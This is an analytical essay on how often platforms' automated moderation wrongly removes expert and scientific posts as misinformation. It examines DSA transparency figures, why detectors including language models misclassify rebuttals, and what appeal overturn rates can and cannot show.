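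Many of these removals may have been of comments. The total covers videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The addition of comments probably explains much of the increase from the 27.8 million removals that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives for the first half of the year.

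It is less clear who did the confirming. A company can estimate precision by having careful reviewers judge a random sample of removals. Or it can count the decisions it reversed, usually after an appeal, and treat the rest as correct. TikTok has relied on reversals before. In its DSA report for September 2023, it named the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated removals. In the next report, for October to December 2023, it defined accuracy as the share of videos and ads for which the original decision "was upheld or maintained", and error as the share for which it was overturned. That gave an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%.

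"Maintained" almost certainly includes decisions that nobody challenged. In the same quarter, TikTok received 1.59 million appeals from uploaders and advertisers and lifted 945,095 restrictions, so the error rate among appealed decisions would have been far higher than 1.4%. Under this definition, if a pharmacologist's video is wrongly removed and they don't appeal, the removal counts as accurate. If the company calculated 97.6% in a similar way, 2.5 million is the number of reversals, and the number of wrong removals is larger.

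TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%), according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That share is twice the error rate implied for automated decisions in the EU, but it covers only videos and includes removals by human moderators.

The average error rate in the 2023 report hides differences between groups, with rates ranging from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. Either the software made more mistakes on Greek users' content or Greek users were more inclined to appeal, and a rate based on reversals can't show which.

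Averaging across subjects hides even more, because a precision of 97.6% overall would be compatible with a very poor misinformation filter. TikTok files misinformation under "Integrity & Authenticity", along with violations such as fake engagement. This heading accounted for 194,127 of the 6.3 million items that TikTok removed automatically under its Community Guidelines in that quarter. Even if half of those removals had been wrong, they would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall share of wrong removals. The true share was probably well below half, since TikTok says it removes posts automatically only when violations are clear-cut and leaves harder misinformation cases to specially trained moderators.

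Automation has since increased slightly. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If precision stayed the same, that would mean another 2.3 million mistakes.

### One in ten or one in a thousand

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that in 2019, independent experts working on a report commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall. Meta estimates precision from samples and released its first worldwide figures in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

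To get these figures, Meta samples the content it has acted on and estimates how much of it actually broke the rules. The estimate covers decisions by human reviewers as well as software. The sample includes posts regardless of whether anyone appealed, which is a clear advantage over counting reversals. Davy points out that many people whose innocent posts are removed never complain, and that some groups complain much more readily than others.

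Estimates from a sample still depend on how reviewers label it. In the same quarter, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity on both its platforms and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which had altered how they labelled samples. A change in training could also shift measured precision in this way.

Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That share is much smaller than the share of removals that were mistakes, about one in ten, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. It is close to a false positive rate, since nearly everything people post is acceptable. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that there were more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three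 months.

The "less than 0.1%" figure is an average over hundreds of billions of posts, including holiday photographs and birthday greetings that no health filter would have considered. Those posts lower the average but don't reduce the risk to a post about vaccine side effects such as myocarditis, so the figure should not be read as a measure of that risk.

### Eight platforms on one template

The EU has tried to make such figures comparable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template, which the largest platforms have had to use since the second half of 2025 to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results from eight social networks.

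The three measures can be checked against each other. If they all describe the same set of posts, they determine how much of that set consisted of violations:

Base rate = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column of the table gives the result, as a range where the platform's rounding leaves it uncertain.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
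|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

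The platforms were evidently measuring different things. Violations could plausibly make up about 1% of ordinary posts, but not 96% of everything uploaded to TikTok. TikTok must have used a set made up almost entirely of violations, such as posts it had already removed or reviewed. Its recall is also 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. "Recall" here therefore probably means the share of known violations that software handled, which would exclude violations that nobody found.

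The change of method also makes TikTok's accuracy appear to fall, from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 to 91.8% in the second. TikTok didn't explain in the earlier announcement how it had calculated its figure, and the new template may account for the whole drop.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the reported figure. They may be averages over several countries or classifiers. YouTube's recall for users' content would mean that its software missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, yet its accuracy is nearly 99%, much like that of the switched-off filter in the invented example. It is more likely that YouTube defines recall in an unusual way than that its filter is so ineffective. Precision is more relevant to wrongful removals, and YouTube's, the lowest in the table,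 implies that about one automated action in seven was wrong.

Facebook's 96% for the EU covers only automated moderation, while the "more than 90%" that Meta gives for the whole world includes decisions by people, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Part of the problem is the template, which asks for all three measures "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because it also depends on the violations that stayed up. Finding those takes a lot of reviewing. In the invented example, only 2,000 of the 972,200 posts that the filter leaves up are violations, so reviewers who checked 1,000 of those posts at random would find about two violations. Companies have to explain their methods in an accompanying text, but Davy considers the accuracy figures that platforms have so far published under the DSA "essentially meaningless". That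 seems too harsh for precision, which companies can at least estimate from removed posts, but fair for any ranking of the platforms.

The template is weakest on differences between groups. It requires a breakdown by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had reported by country instead and that Pinterest had given no breakdown. For other groups, such as demographic categories, the European Commission asks companies to describe how error rates vary only "where possible", and it lists the false positive rate as an example of a figure they may add. A platform could use that space to report how often its health filter wrongly flags doctors, but the regulation does not require it to measure this.

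## Why detectors mistake expert material for misinformation

Even an accurate overall error rate doesn't explain why a filter wrongly flags a particular doctor's post. Platforms keep their classifiers private, so most evidence on the causes comes from detectors built by researchers and from language models that anyone can test. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025) reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection. Of the papers that gave performance figures, about 70% reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task, and a few reported close to 100%.

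Very few of these detectors checked facts. Most used a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany false claims and is easier to measure, such as emotional wording or an unreliable publisher. Every detector in the review that judged whole news articles worked this way. A proxy can be right most of the time and still fail on expert writing, because experts write about the same subjects as the people spreading false claims and often quote their claims.

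### Shared vocabulary

The simplest text classifiers give each word a weight and add up the weights to get a score. They don't analyze what a post claims, so if most training posts containing "myocarditis" make false claims about vaccines, the word will raise the score of every later post that contains it, including a cardiologist's. Larger neural networks take context into account, but they can still rely on the same words if those words predict the training labels well.

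Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how far seven detectors relied on surface features across 16 datasets. In one experiment, they selected training posts so that the false ones mostly had a negative tone and the true ones a positive tone, then reversed the pairing in the test. DeBERTa, a language model they had trained as a detector, was 31% accurate on a set of Twitter rumours, compared with 90% after training on a random selection. They also had another language model rewrite posts so that simple or complex wording matched whether a post was true or false, and again reversed the pairing in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80% to 6%, so its verdicts had depended almost entirely on the wording.

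Because the researchers deliberately built a strong bias into the training data, these results show what can mislead a detector but not how often this happens in practice. On a dataset about vaccines, reversing the tone lowered DeBERTa's score by only six percentage points. That is mildly reassuring about tone, but the researchers did not test individual technical terms.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave language models replies that rebutted false claims, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines, and asked whether each reply was misinformation. The rebuttals that GPT-4 wrongly flagged contained "vaccine", "gene", "mRNA", "DNA" and "CDC" significantly more often than the ones it passed. The rebuttals it passed had more words such as "fake", "lies" and "misleading". GPT-4 was therefore more likely to flag a calm explanation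 of how an mRNA vaccine works, which is what an expert is more likely to write, than an angry denunciation.

### Quoting a claim to refute it

People usually have to repeat a false claim to correct it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that vaccines alter DNA is using the claim, while someone who writes that the claim "vaccines alter DNA" is false is only mentioning it. A classifier that relies on wording may score the two posts similarly.

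GPT-4 wrongly classified 10% of the rebuttals in the study by Gligorić and colleagues as misinformation, and GPT-3.5 did so for 22%. GPT-4's error rate was 25% for rebuttals that contained quotation marks, even though these show that the words belong to someone else. The percentages suggest that there were only about 20 such rebuttals. When the researchers explained the difference between quoting a claim and making it, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its error rate on rebuttals fell from 10% to 4%. The share of real misinformation it caught fell only from 92% to 90%.

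GPT-4 is an old model now, and even simple classifiers can learn to distinguish using a slur from condemning it if the cues are clear. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested classifiers on both kinds of sentence in mixed Hindi and English, with the slurs masked. The best classifier passed all 72 condemnations, though it missed 14 of the 72 insults. The condemnations contained plain cues such as "don't say" and "wrong", but a scientist may state a false claim three sentences before giving the evidence against it.

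Rebuttals are common enough for these errors to matter. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) used software to sort tweets from 2020 and 2021 and found 264,737 that took a side on a known false claim. About a quarter of them, 68,815, opposed the claim. A filter with GPT-4's original error rate would have flagged about 7,000 of those, although most of the people who wrote them were presumably not experts.

### Labels taken from the publisher

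Gligorić and colleagues also tested a ready-made fake-news detector based on the language model RoBERTa. It flagged 98% of the rebuttals and 95% of the false posts, so the problem was less a failure to recognise quotation than a tendency to classify nearly everything as fake. Its training data probably explain this. For this detector, the researchers cite the paper that introduced ISOT, a collection in which the true articles all come from Reuters and the false ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A detector trained on ISOT can learn that true text reads like Reuters copy, which tweets do not.

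Developers label articles by publisher because checking each one takes far longer. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined what detectors learn from the ISOT dataset's 21,417 true and 23,481 false articles. A classifier given only each article's subject tag sorted them perfectly, because no tag appeared in both groups. After Verma removed the tags, the name Reuters and all duplicates, a classifier that read the text still scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered the score only to 0.93, so the clues must have been spread throughout the writing. The models trained on ISOT did little better than chance on a separate collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

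Xiao and Mayer exposed the same weakness by changing the facts in articles while keeping the style. They took a published detector that was 99.5% accurate on the ISOT dataset and tested it on 100 New York Times articles. In half of the articles, they had swapped names, negated verbs or altered statistics. The detector accepted 71% of the unaltered articles and 74% of the altered ones, so it failed to detect the errors and wrongly rejected 29% of the accurate articles.

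The results for Reuters articles are harder to interpret. The detector rejected every unaltered article in the half-altered set, yet it had accepted 73% of the same 100 articles before any were altered. The two figures can't both be right if the detector was the same, so the New York Times result is safer to rely on.

Researchers re-ran a system that rates whole news sites using their articles, web traffic, social media accounts and other features. In 11 of 12 tests, the text alone gave results comparable to using all the features. A system that appears to weigh many kinds of evidence may therefore depend mostly on a site's writing style.

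Labelling by publisher has some basis. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) checked samples of articles from low-credibility sites and could verify fewer than 15% of those that made a factual claim. Labelling everything on such sites "false" would therefore be right in most cases, but wrong for perhaps one article in seven. The choice of list matters even more. Xiao and Mayer cite research in which the share of misinformation in news about the 2016 US election ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site supplied the ratings.

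A detector that has learned newsroom style has no sound basis for scoring a preprint or a researcher's thread of posts, because neither comes from a newsroom. In *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?*, Horne compares the prediction for an article unlike anything in the training data to a coin toss.

### Who shares a post

Some detectors score a post by the accounts that spread it instead of by its content. If accounts that have often shared false stories start sharing a new link, the link's score rises. This method can work in any language, and rewording the post does not defeat it.

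Xiao and Mayer re-ran TrollMagnifier, a detector that looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. The only one of its six features that consistently gave an accuracy above 60% was how often an account commented on posts that trolls had also commented on. An expert who often corrects trolls will also score high on this feature.

*Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues, 2025) examined about 407 million tweets from 2020 to 2023. About 1.2 million users had shared at least one scientific publication, and 45% of them had also shared at least one link to an unreliable source, compared with 14% of all users in the dataset.

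The 45% figure counts anyone who shared science and at least one link to an unreliable site, so it doesn't show that nearly half of these people habitually spread falsehoods. Very active users were more likely to be counted, and the unreliable category included satire and political news sites. The ratings also applied to whole websites, so they have the same problem as publisher labels.

The researchers then took the 7,905 publications that at least 100 users had shared and ranked them by the percentage of those users who had also posted unreliable links. The midpoint was 76%. Preprints made up 17.2% of the publications above the midpoint and 10.1% of those below it.

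If a platform demoted every publication above that midpoint, it would demote half of all the publications, but about 63% of the preprints (680 of 1,077) and only 48% of the rest. This would happen even if the filter had no information about which papers were preprints, because it would penalise papers based on who liked them, which their authors can't control.

Such a filter would also be a poor way to find bad science. Only 0.2% of the publications above the midpoint had been retracted, compared with 0.1% below it, so the platform would demote about 3,950 publications to catch eight retracted ones. Papers can be wrong without being retracted, and those above the midpoint had fewer citations on average (108 against 370), so the signal may have some relation to quality. But the publication that attracted the most users who had shared unreliable links was an article in the BMJ, a leading medical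 journal, about data integrity in Pfizer's vaccine trial. These users made up 90% of the people who shared it, and 94% of them had also shared reliable sources.

### Facts that change after training

Labels can become outdated, as they did when mask advice changed. This affects researchers heavily because they are often the first to post new evidence.

Academic tests rarely measure how often detectors mistake expert material for misinformation. In Xiao and Mayer's review, about half of the papers on checking individual claims used PolitiFact ratings or LIAR, a fixed collection of those ratings from 2017. Papers that used LIAR were published an average of two years after it. Across the whole review, fewer than 10% of the methods were tested on current data and fewer than 5% in a live setting. The few papers that reported live tests found steep drops in performance.

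Those drops may also reflect changes in the mix of material, not just changes in the facts. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) found that the share of false claims among PolitiFact's ratings rose sharply from 2020, so a detector built in 2019 would soon have faced both a new subject and a new base rate. Verma, however, found that training on one period of ISOT and testing on another barely reduced performance. That offers limited reassurance, because a detector that relies on house style doesn't use the facts at all.

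People can also start using a paper differently while its content stays the same. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues describe a 2015 study of coronaviruses that people later cited as evidence that the COVID-19 virus was engineered. The publisher added a note that the paper was being used to support unverified theories. A classifier trained on posts from 2020 could learn to treat any link to the study as suspicious, even in a virologist's post.

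Letting a model look up current sources should help. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) tested whether a version of Meta's Llama model could identify misinformation in headlines. Without outside sources, Llama correctly passed 69% of the factual headlines and caught 53% of the false ones. With them, it caught nearly all of the false ones. Lookup is less useful for a finding posted the same day, since the available sources may all predate it.

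### One decision copied to many posts

In most of the research, a detector has to classify an unfamiliar text on its own. Xiao and Mayer found that platforms work very differently, relying mostly on user reports and human moderators. Software then applies human decisions more widely, for example by finding posts similar to ones that people have already flagged.

Matching software can turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content get similar lists. It then treats two posts as the same if their lists are within a set distance of each other. "The vaccine causes myocarditis" and "The vaccine rarely causes myocarditis, and most patients recover" could easily fall within that distance. Increasing the distance catches more reworded copies of a false claim, but also more corrections of it.

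Even software that matches posts to fact-checked claims perfectly will repeat the fact-checkers' mistakes. Suppose fact-checkers rate 1,000 claims as false and get ten of them wrong, and the software applies each rating to 500 posts. The ten mistakes become 5,000 wrongful actions. The error rate is still 1%, but every post matched to those ten claims is a false positive. A researcher who works on one of them can't solve the problem by posting again, because the new post will match too. However, reversing a single rating could restore all 500 posts if the company applies the reversal to every post it matched.

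Platforms do not seem to publish error rates for matching, but researchers have measured how often TikTok applied its COVID-19 labels, using a cruder method in which a hashtag was probably enough to trigger a label. In *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022) collected more than 41,000 videos with pandemic-related hashtags in May 2021. TikTok had labelled 99% of those tagged #coronavirus and 98% of those tagged #covidvaccinesideeffects, but only 23% of those tagged #mrna and 10% of those tagged #mask.

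Uploaders often add popular hashtags that have nothing to do with their videos. In a random sample of TikTok videos, 143 English-language videos were unrelated to COVID-19, and 33 of them (23%) carried a COVID-19 label. Every video in the sample had a pandemic-related hashtag, so the rate for TikTok as a whole was certainly much lower. These labels were clear mistakes but not very harmful, since they only invited viewers to learn more about the disease or the vaccines.

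Labels on videos about COVID-19 are harder to judge. Of 222 such videos, 37% were harmless and had a label, while 8% contained misinformation or harmful material and had none. If TikTok's rule was to label everything about the pandemic, the labels on harmless videos were correct. But like Meta's topic labels, they did not distinguish a cardiologist's videos from an anti-vaccine campaigner's.

### Borderline posts about cancer

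Modern language models can follow an argument across several sentences and don't need articles labelled by publisher, but they still have to decide what counts as misinformation. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash to screen 133,813 Reddit posts from communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. The researchers chose these two from 21 models partly because each caught 98% of the misinformation in a test set labelled by cancer specialists.

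Between them, the two models flagged 4,883 posts as misinformation, but both flagged only 1,730 of these, or 35%. For the other 65%, the label depended on which model was used. The models agreed on almost 98% of all posts, but only because neither model flagged anything in nearly all of them.

Agreement between models did not prove that a post was misinformation either. GPT-4o and Gemini each wrongly flagged about 17% of the 234 acceptable posts in the test set. Calculated from the published rates, that is 40 posts for GPT-4o and 39 for Gemini, with 37 posts flagged by both. Requiring both models to agree would therefore have prevented only three of GPT-4o's mistakes and two of Gemini's.

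The researchers built the test set from 200 posts that several other models had all flagged and 200 that those models had all passed. The specialists found misinformation in 161 of the 400, so they did not confirm at least 39 of the 200 flags, about one in five. The 17% rate cannot apply to ordinary posts in these communities, since GPT-4o flagged only 2.2% of the whole collection. It mostly reflects posts that language models tend to flag but specialists do not consider misinformation.

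About 32% of the 1,730 flagged posts only asked about a doubtful claim, without accepting or rejecting it, although a model also did this sorting, and not very accurately. Pessianzadeh and colleagues warn that automated classification can wrongly flag good-faith questions and legitimate concerns from patients. The specialists agreed closely on whether a post contained misinformation but poorly on how risky it was, so a rule based on the degree of harm would be harder to apply consistently.

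Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4o on the cancer test. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on claims that PolitiFact had rated. The model recognised 91% of the false or mostly false claims but only 66% of the 201 true or mostly true ones. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful, so the true ones they check are probably more surprising than most true statements, as new scientific results often are.

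*ReFACT* (2025) comes closer to scientific writing. It tests whether models can distinguish genuine answers on r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, from versions with a planted error. The test has 1,001 question-and-answer pairs across ten fields, and models had difficulty with it at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Today's leading models may well do better, but a model that can't find the planted error has no sound basis for passing the genuine answer and flagging the altered one.

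## What appeals and reinstatements show

Appeals give some evidence of how often live platforms wrongly remove posts. Tests on prepared datasets can show how a detector fails, but they cannot measure that frequency. When someone contests a removal, a reviewer looks at the post again and upholds or reverses the decision. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse.

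On some platforms, reviewers reverse nearly half of the appealed decisions they look at. The error rate across all removals may be different, because people contest only a small share of removals, and that share is not a random sample.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose two filters each remove 1,000 posts. The first removes 20 by mistake, and all 20 authors appeal. The second removes 500 by mistake, but only 20 of those authors appeal. In each case, 30 people who did break the rules also appeal. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, each filter has 50 appeals, 20 reinstatements and an overturn rate of 40%, even though 2% of the first filter's removals were mistakes, compared with 50% of the second's.

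The overturn rate doesn't reliably match the error rate, because the people who appeal aren't typical of everyone who lost a post. Someone who is sure that a removal was a mistake has more reason to appeal than someone who posted a scam, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. But some people appeal every removal, and many whose posts broke no rules never appeal. A doctor who posts between shifts may lose little by accepting a removal, while a full-time video creator may depend on one video for a month's income. No platform seems to publish how often doctors or researchers appeal, so nobody can correct for this in their case.

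Reviewers also make mistakes. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. That should reduce errors, but a second person applying the same rule to the same unfamiliar material may well repeat them. In *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact says TikTok removed a video in which a staff member gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok classed the video as "violent and criminal behaviour" and rejected the appeal. If Full Fact describes its video fairly, TikTok's statistics record a wrongful removal as correct.

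A reviewer may also never see the evidence that would settle an appeal. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree or provide supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, a cardiologist who contested a removal would have trouble showing the reviewer the paper behind the post.

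### What appeals can establish

Appeals put limits on the error rate, though the limits are usually far apart. Let N be the number of removals, A the number that reviewers looked at again, and R the number they restored. If we assume that reviewers are always right, then R removals were wrong and A − R were right, but the appeals don't show how many of the other N − A were wrong.

If all the unreviewed removals were right, the wrongful share is R/N. If they were all wrong, the number of wrongful removals is N − A + R. Therefore:

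R/N ≤ wrongful share of removals ≤ (N − A + R)/N

For 1,000 removals, 50 reviews and 20 reinstatements, the wrongful share lies between 2% and 97%. Both invented filters fit within that range.

The distance between the two limits is (N − A)/N, the share of removals that nobody reviewed. In the example, it is 95 percentage points. A higher overturn rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

A company can estimate the wrongful share much better by reviewing a random sample of the removals that nobody contested. Suppose it reviews 200 of the 950 and finds ten mistakes, or 5%. At that rate, the 950 include about 48 more wrongful removals, which brings the total to about 68 and the wrongful share to about 7%. Meta uses this kind of sampling to estimate precision but doesn't publish the estimates for scientific posts.

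The limits shift if reviewers are sometimes wrong. Suppose they miss a fifth of the wrongful removals they review and mistakenly reverse 5% of the proper ones. Twenty reinstatements out of 50 appeals would then imply about 23 wrongful removals, and the lower limit would be 2.3% instead of 2%. Errors of that size affect the estimate far less than the 950 posts nobody reviewed. They could matter more for technical posts if reviewers uphold most of the wrongful removals because they can't follow the argument.

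### Meta's COVID-19 removals

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, according to the Oversight Board. If the reviewers who restored the posts were right, at least 4.8% of the removals were mistakes, or about 45,000 a month.

The Board's opinion doesn't give the number of appeals that Meta assessed, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the wrongful share. As a hypothetical example, if Meta assessed two million appeals, its overturn rate was 65% and the wrongful share could have been as high as 97%. If it assessed ten million, the overturn rate was 13% and the wrongful share could not have exceeded 68%. The two published figures are consistent with either case. Meta also reviewed appeals only when it had capacity, and a company short of reviewers might sensibly start with the removals most likely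 to be wrong, which would raise the overturn rate further.

The 4.8% covers only enforcement errors, so it excludes posts that Facebook removed correctly under a rule it later dropped, such as the ban on calling the virus man-made.

It is also unclear how much expert material was among the restored posts. Many of the 1.3 million could have been jokes, questions and personal stories, which the guidelines protected. These are probably easy for a classifier to misread and easy for a human reviewer to recognise. The guidelines made no such exception for an expert's flat statement of a result, so an appeal over one may have been less likely to succeed than an appeal over a joke.

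### YouTube in 2020

In the spring of 2020, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, and it published figures on the results. Normally the software sends suspect videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them as acceptable every quarter, but the pandemic kept most of those reviewers at home. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that the alternative was to remove only what its remaining staff could check, and that it knew its choice would also remove some acceptable videos.

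From April to June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than in any earlier quarter and over twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals also doubled, and reviewers reinstated 50% of the appealed videos, up from 25%.

The table compares that quarter with one before the pandemic and one several years later. Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication about online video, reported the figures for late 2019. The number of appeals in 2020 comes from the polling company YouGov, and the last row from Google. I calculated the limits in the final column with the formula above, assuming that YouTube reviewed every appeal.

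| Quarter | Videos removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Overturn rate | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 (1.9%) | 24,000 | 22% | 0.4% to 98.6% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | about 320,000 (2.8%) | about 160,000 | 50% | 1.4% to 98.6% |
| A later quarter, before April 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,453 (5.1%) | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% to 95.7% |

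Between late 2019 and the later quarter, the overturn rate fell from 22% to 15%, while the lower limit on wrongful removals almost doubled, from 0.4% to 0.8%. More people appealed, so reviewers found more mistakes but also saw more appeals without merit. These figures don't show which quarter had the higher error rate.

When YouTube first published these figures, its creator liaison, Matt Koval, told users that a very high overturn rate would suggest many wrongful removals, and that a much lower one would suggest the company never corrected its mistakes. He also pointed out that YouTube's 22% was close to the rates at Reddit (19.2%) and Facebook (24.2%). But a low rate could also mean that a company makes few mistakes, or that many people appeal without good reason. As the example of the two invented filters shows, companies with similar rates aren't necessarily equally accurate.

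The change in 2020 is more informative than any single quarter. Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so people contested about the same share of removals as before, but the overturn rate also doubled. The Markup's *The Failures of Automated Content Moderation* (2021) interpreted the rise in successful appeals as a sign that YouTube had removed many videos in error. This interpretation is fair, mainly because YouTube had announced that it would accept more errors. The overturn rate alone would be weaker evidence, because YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no human had reviewed. Without a strike to clear, people who knew they had broken a rule had less reason to appeal, which would have raised the overturn rate even if the software had been no worse.

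The true share of wrongful removals was probably far below 98.6%. Of the removed videos, 42% had no views and another 24% had between one and ten, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Spam accounts upload many videos like these and seldom appeal. Axios reports 3.2 million removals for spam, 3.8 million for child safety and 1.7 million for nudity.

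Those categories also limit what the episode can show about scientific content. YouTube named child safety and violent extremism as areas where it had accepted lower accuracy, but not medical misinformation, so a doctor's video may have faced much the same risk as before. The published data can't settle this, because YouTube counted medical misinformation under "spam, misleading and scams" until the second quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

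The counts are approximate. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some of a quarter's appeals and reinstatements concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter. In June 2020 Google revised its reinstatement figures for late 2019 because it had wrongly recorded some videos as reinstated. After finding a bug in 2024, it lowered its reinstatement count for the third quarter of 2023 by 15%, from 31,183 to 26,483.

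### Complaints in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hear complaints about their moderation decisions and to publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. These figures cover suspended accounts and reduced visibility as well as removals. Some reversals may have led to removals, since the law also lets people complain when a platform leaves up something they reported.

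In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, and the rest dealt with content that someone had reported as illegal. Almost all of the contested decisions must therefore have concerned the companies' own rules, and the 50 million reversals are mostly cases in which a company decided that it had misapplied them.

Results differ widely between services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the following figures from the companies' filings for July to December 2025:

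| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

Meta's two main platforms appear to fall between YouTube and TikTok, at roughly 30% and 40%. Across all the services that disclosed outcomes, 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions were fully or partially reversed. Shopping platforms raise that average, and disputes over product listings have little to do with scientific speech. The total excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but didn't publish their outcomes. If Google decided them all, the overall rate could be from 28% to 56%.

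Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to "a self-graded error rate". TikTok's rate is nearly five times YouTube's, but the number of decisions behind the complaints suggests that TikTok does not make nearly five times as many mistakes per decision. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reported 258.7 million actions on its own initiative in the same half-year, and YouTube reported 78.2 million, including those on advertisements.

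TikTok reversed 7.1 million of its actions, or about 2.8%, and YouTube reversed 670,000, or about 0.9%. If every uncontested action was also a mistake, the error rates could be as high as 97% for TikTok and 92% for YouTube. The comparison is rough because some complaints concern other kinds of decisions. But the two ranges overlap almost completely, so these figures don't show which company makes more mistakes.

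YouTube's low overturn rate may have more to do with who complains than with how accurate its original decisions are. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints, and YouTube issued 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in Maynard's data. If YouTube judged those complaints fairly, the many baseless ones would lower its overturn rate without making its original decisions any better. If it judged them too harshly, some of the suspended people had valid complaints. The suspensions may also deter others from appealing, such as a researcher who has had one lecture wrongly removed.

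### Appeals Centre Europe

People in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA instead of relying on a platform's own reviewers. In the second half of 2025, people submitted 14,989 such disputes across all large platforms, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves.

Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and it covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 were within its scope, and it made nearly 10,300 decisions.

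In 72% of those decisions, nobody at the centre saw the content. The centre asks the platform for the post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user by default. It issued 7,378 default rulings. When it did examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 cases and agreed in 1,193. Users win default rulings on procedure, so these rulings don't show whether the platform's original decision was right.

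Users won 88% of the centre's cases if default rulings count as reversals, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. Maynard found that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in late 2025 went against the platforms. He suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach that stage, or that the platforms' own reviews may favour the platform. Default rulings are at least as likely an explanation, because the centre handled thousands of disputes in a year and most of its rulings were defaults.

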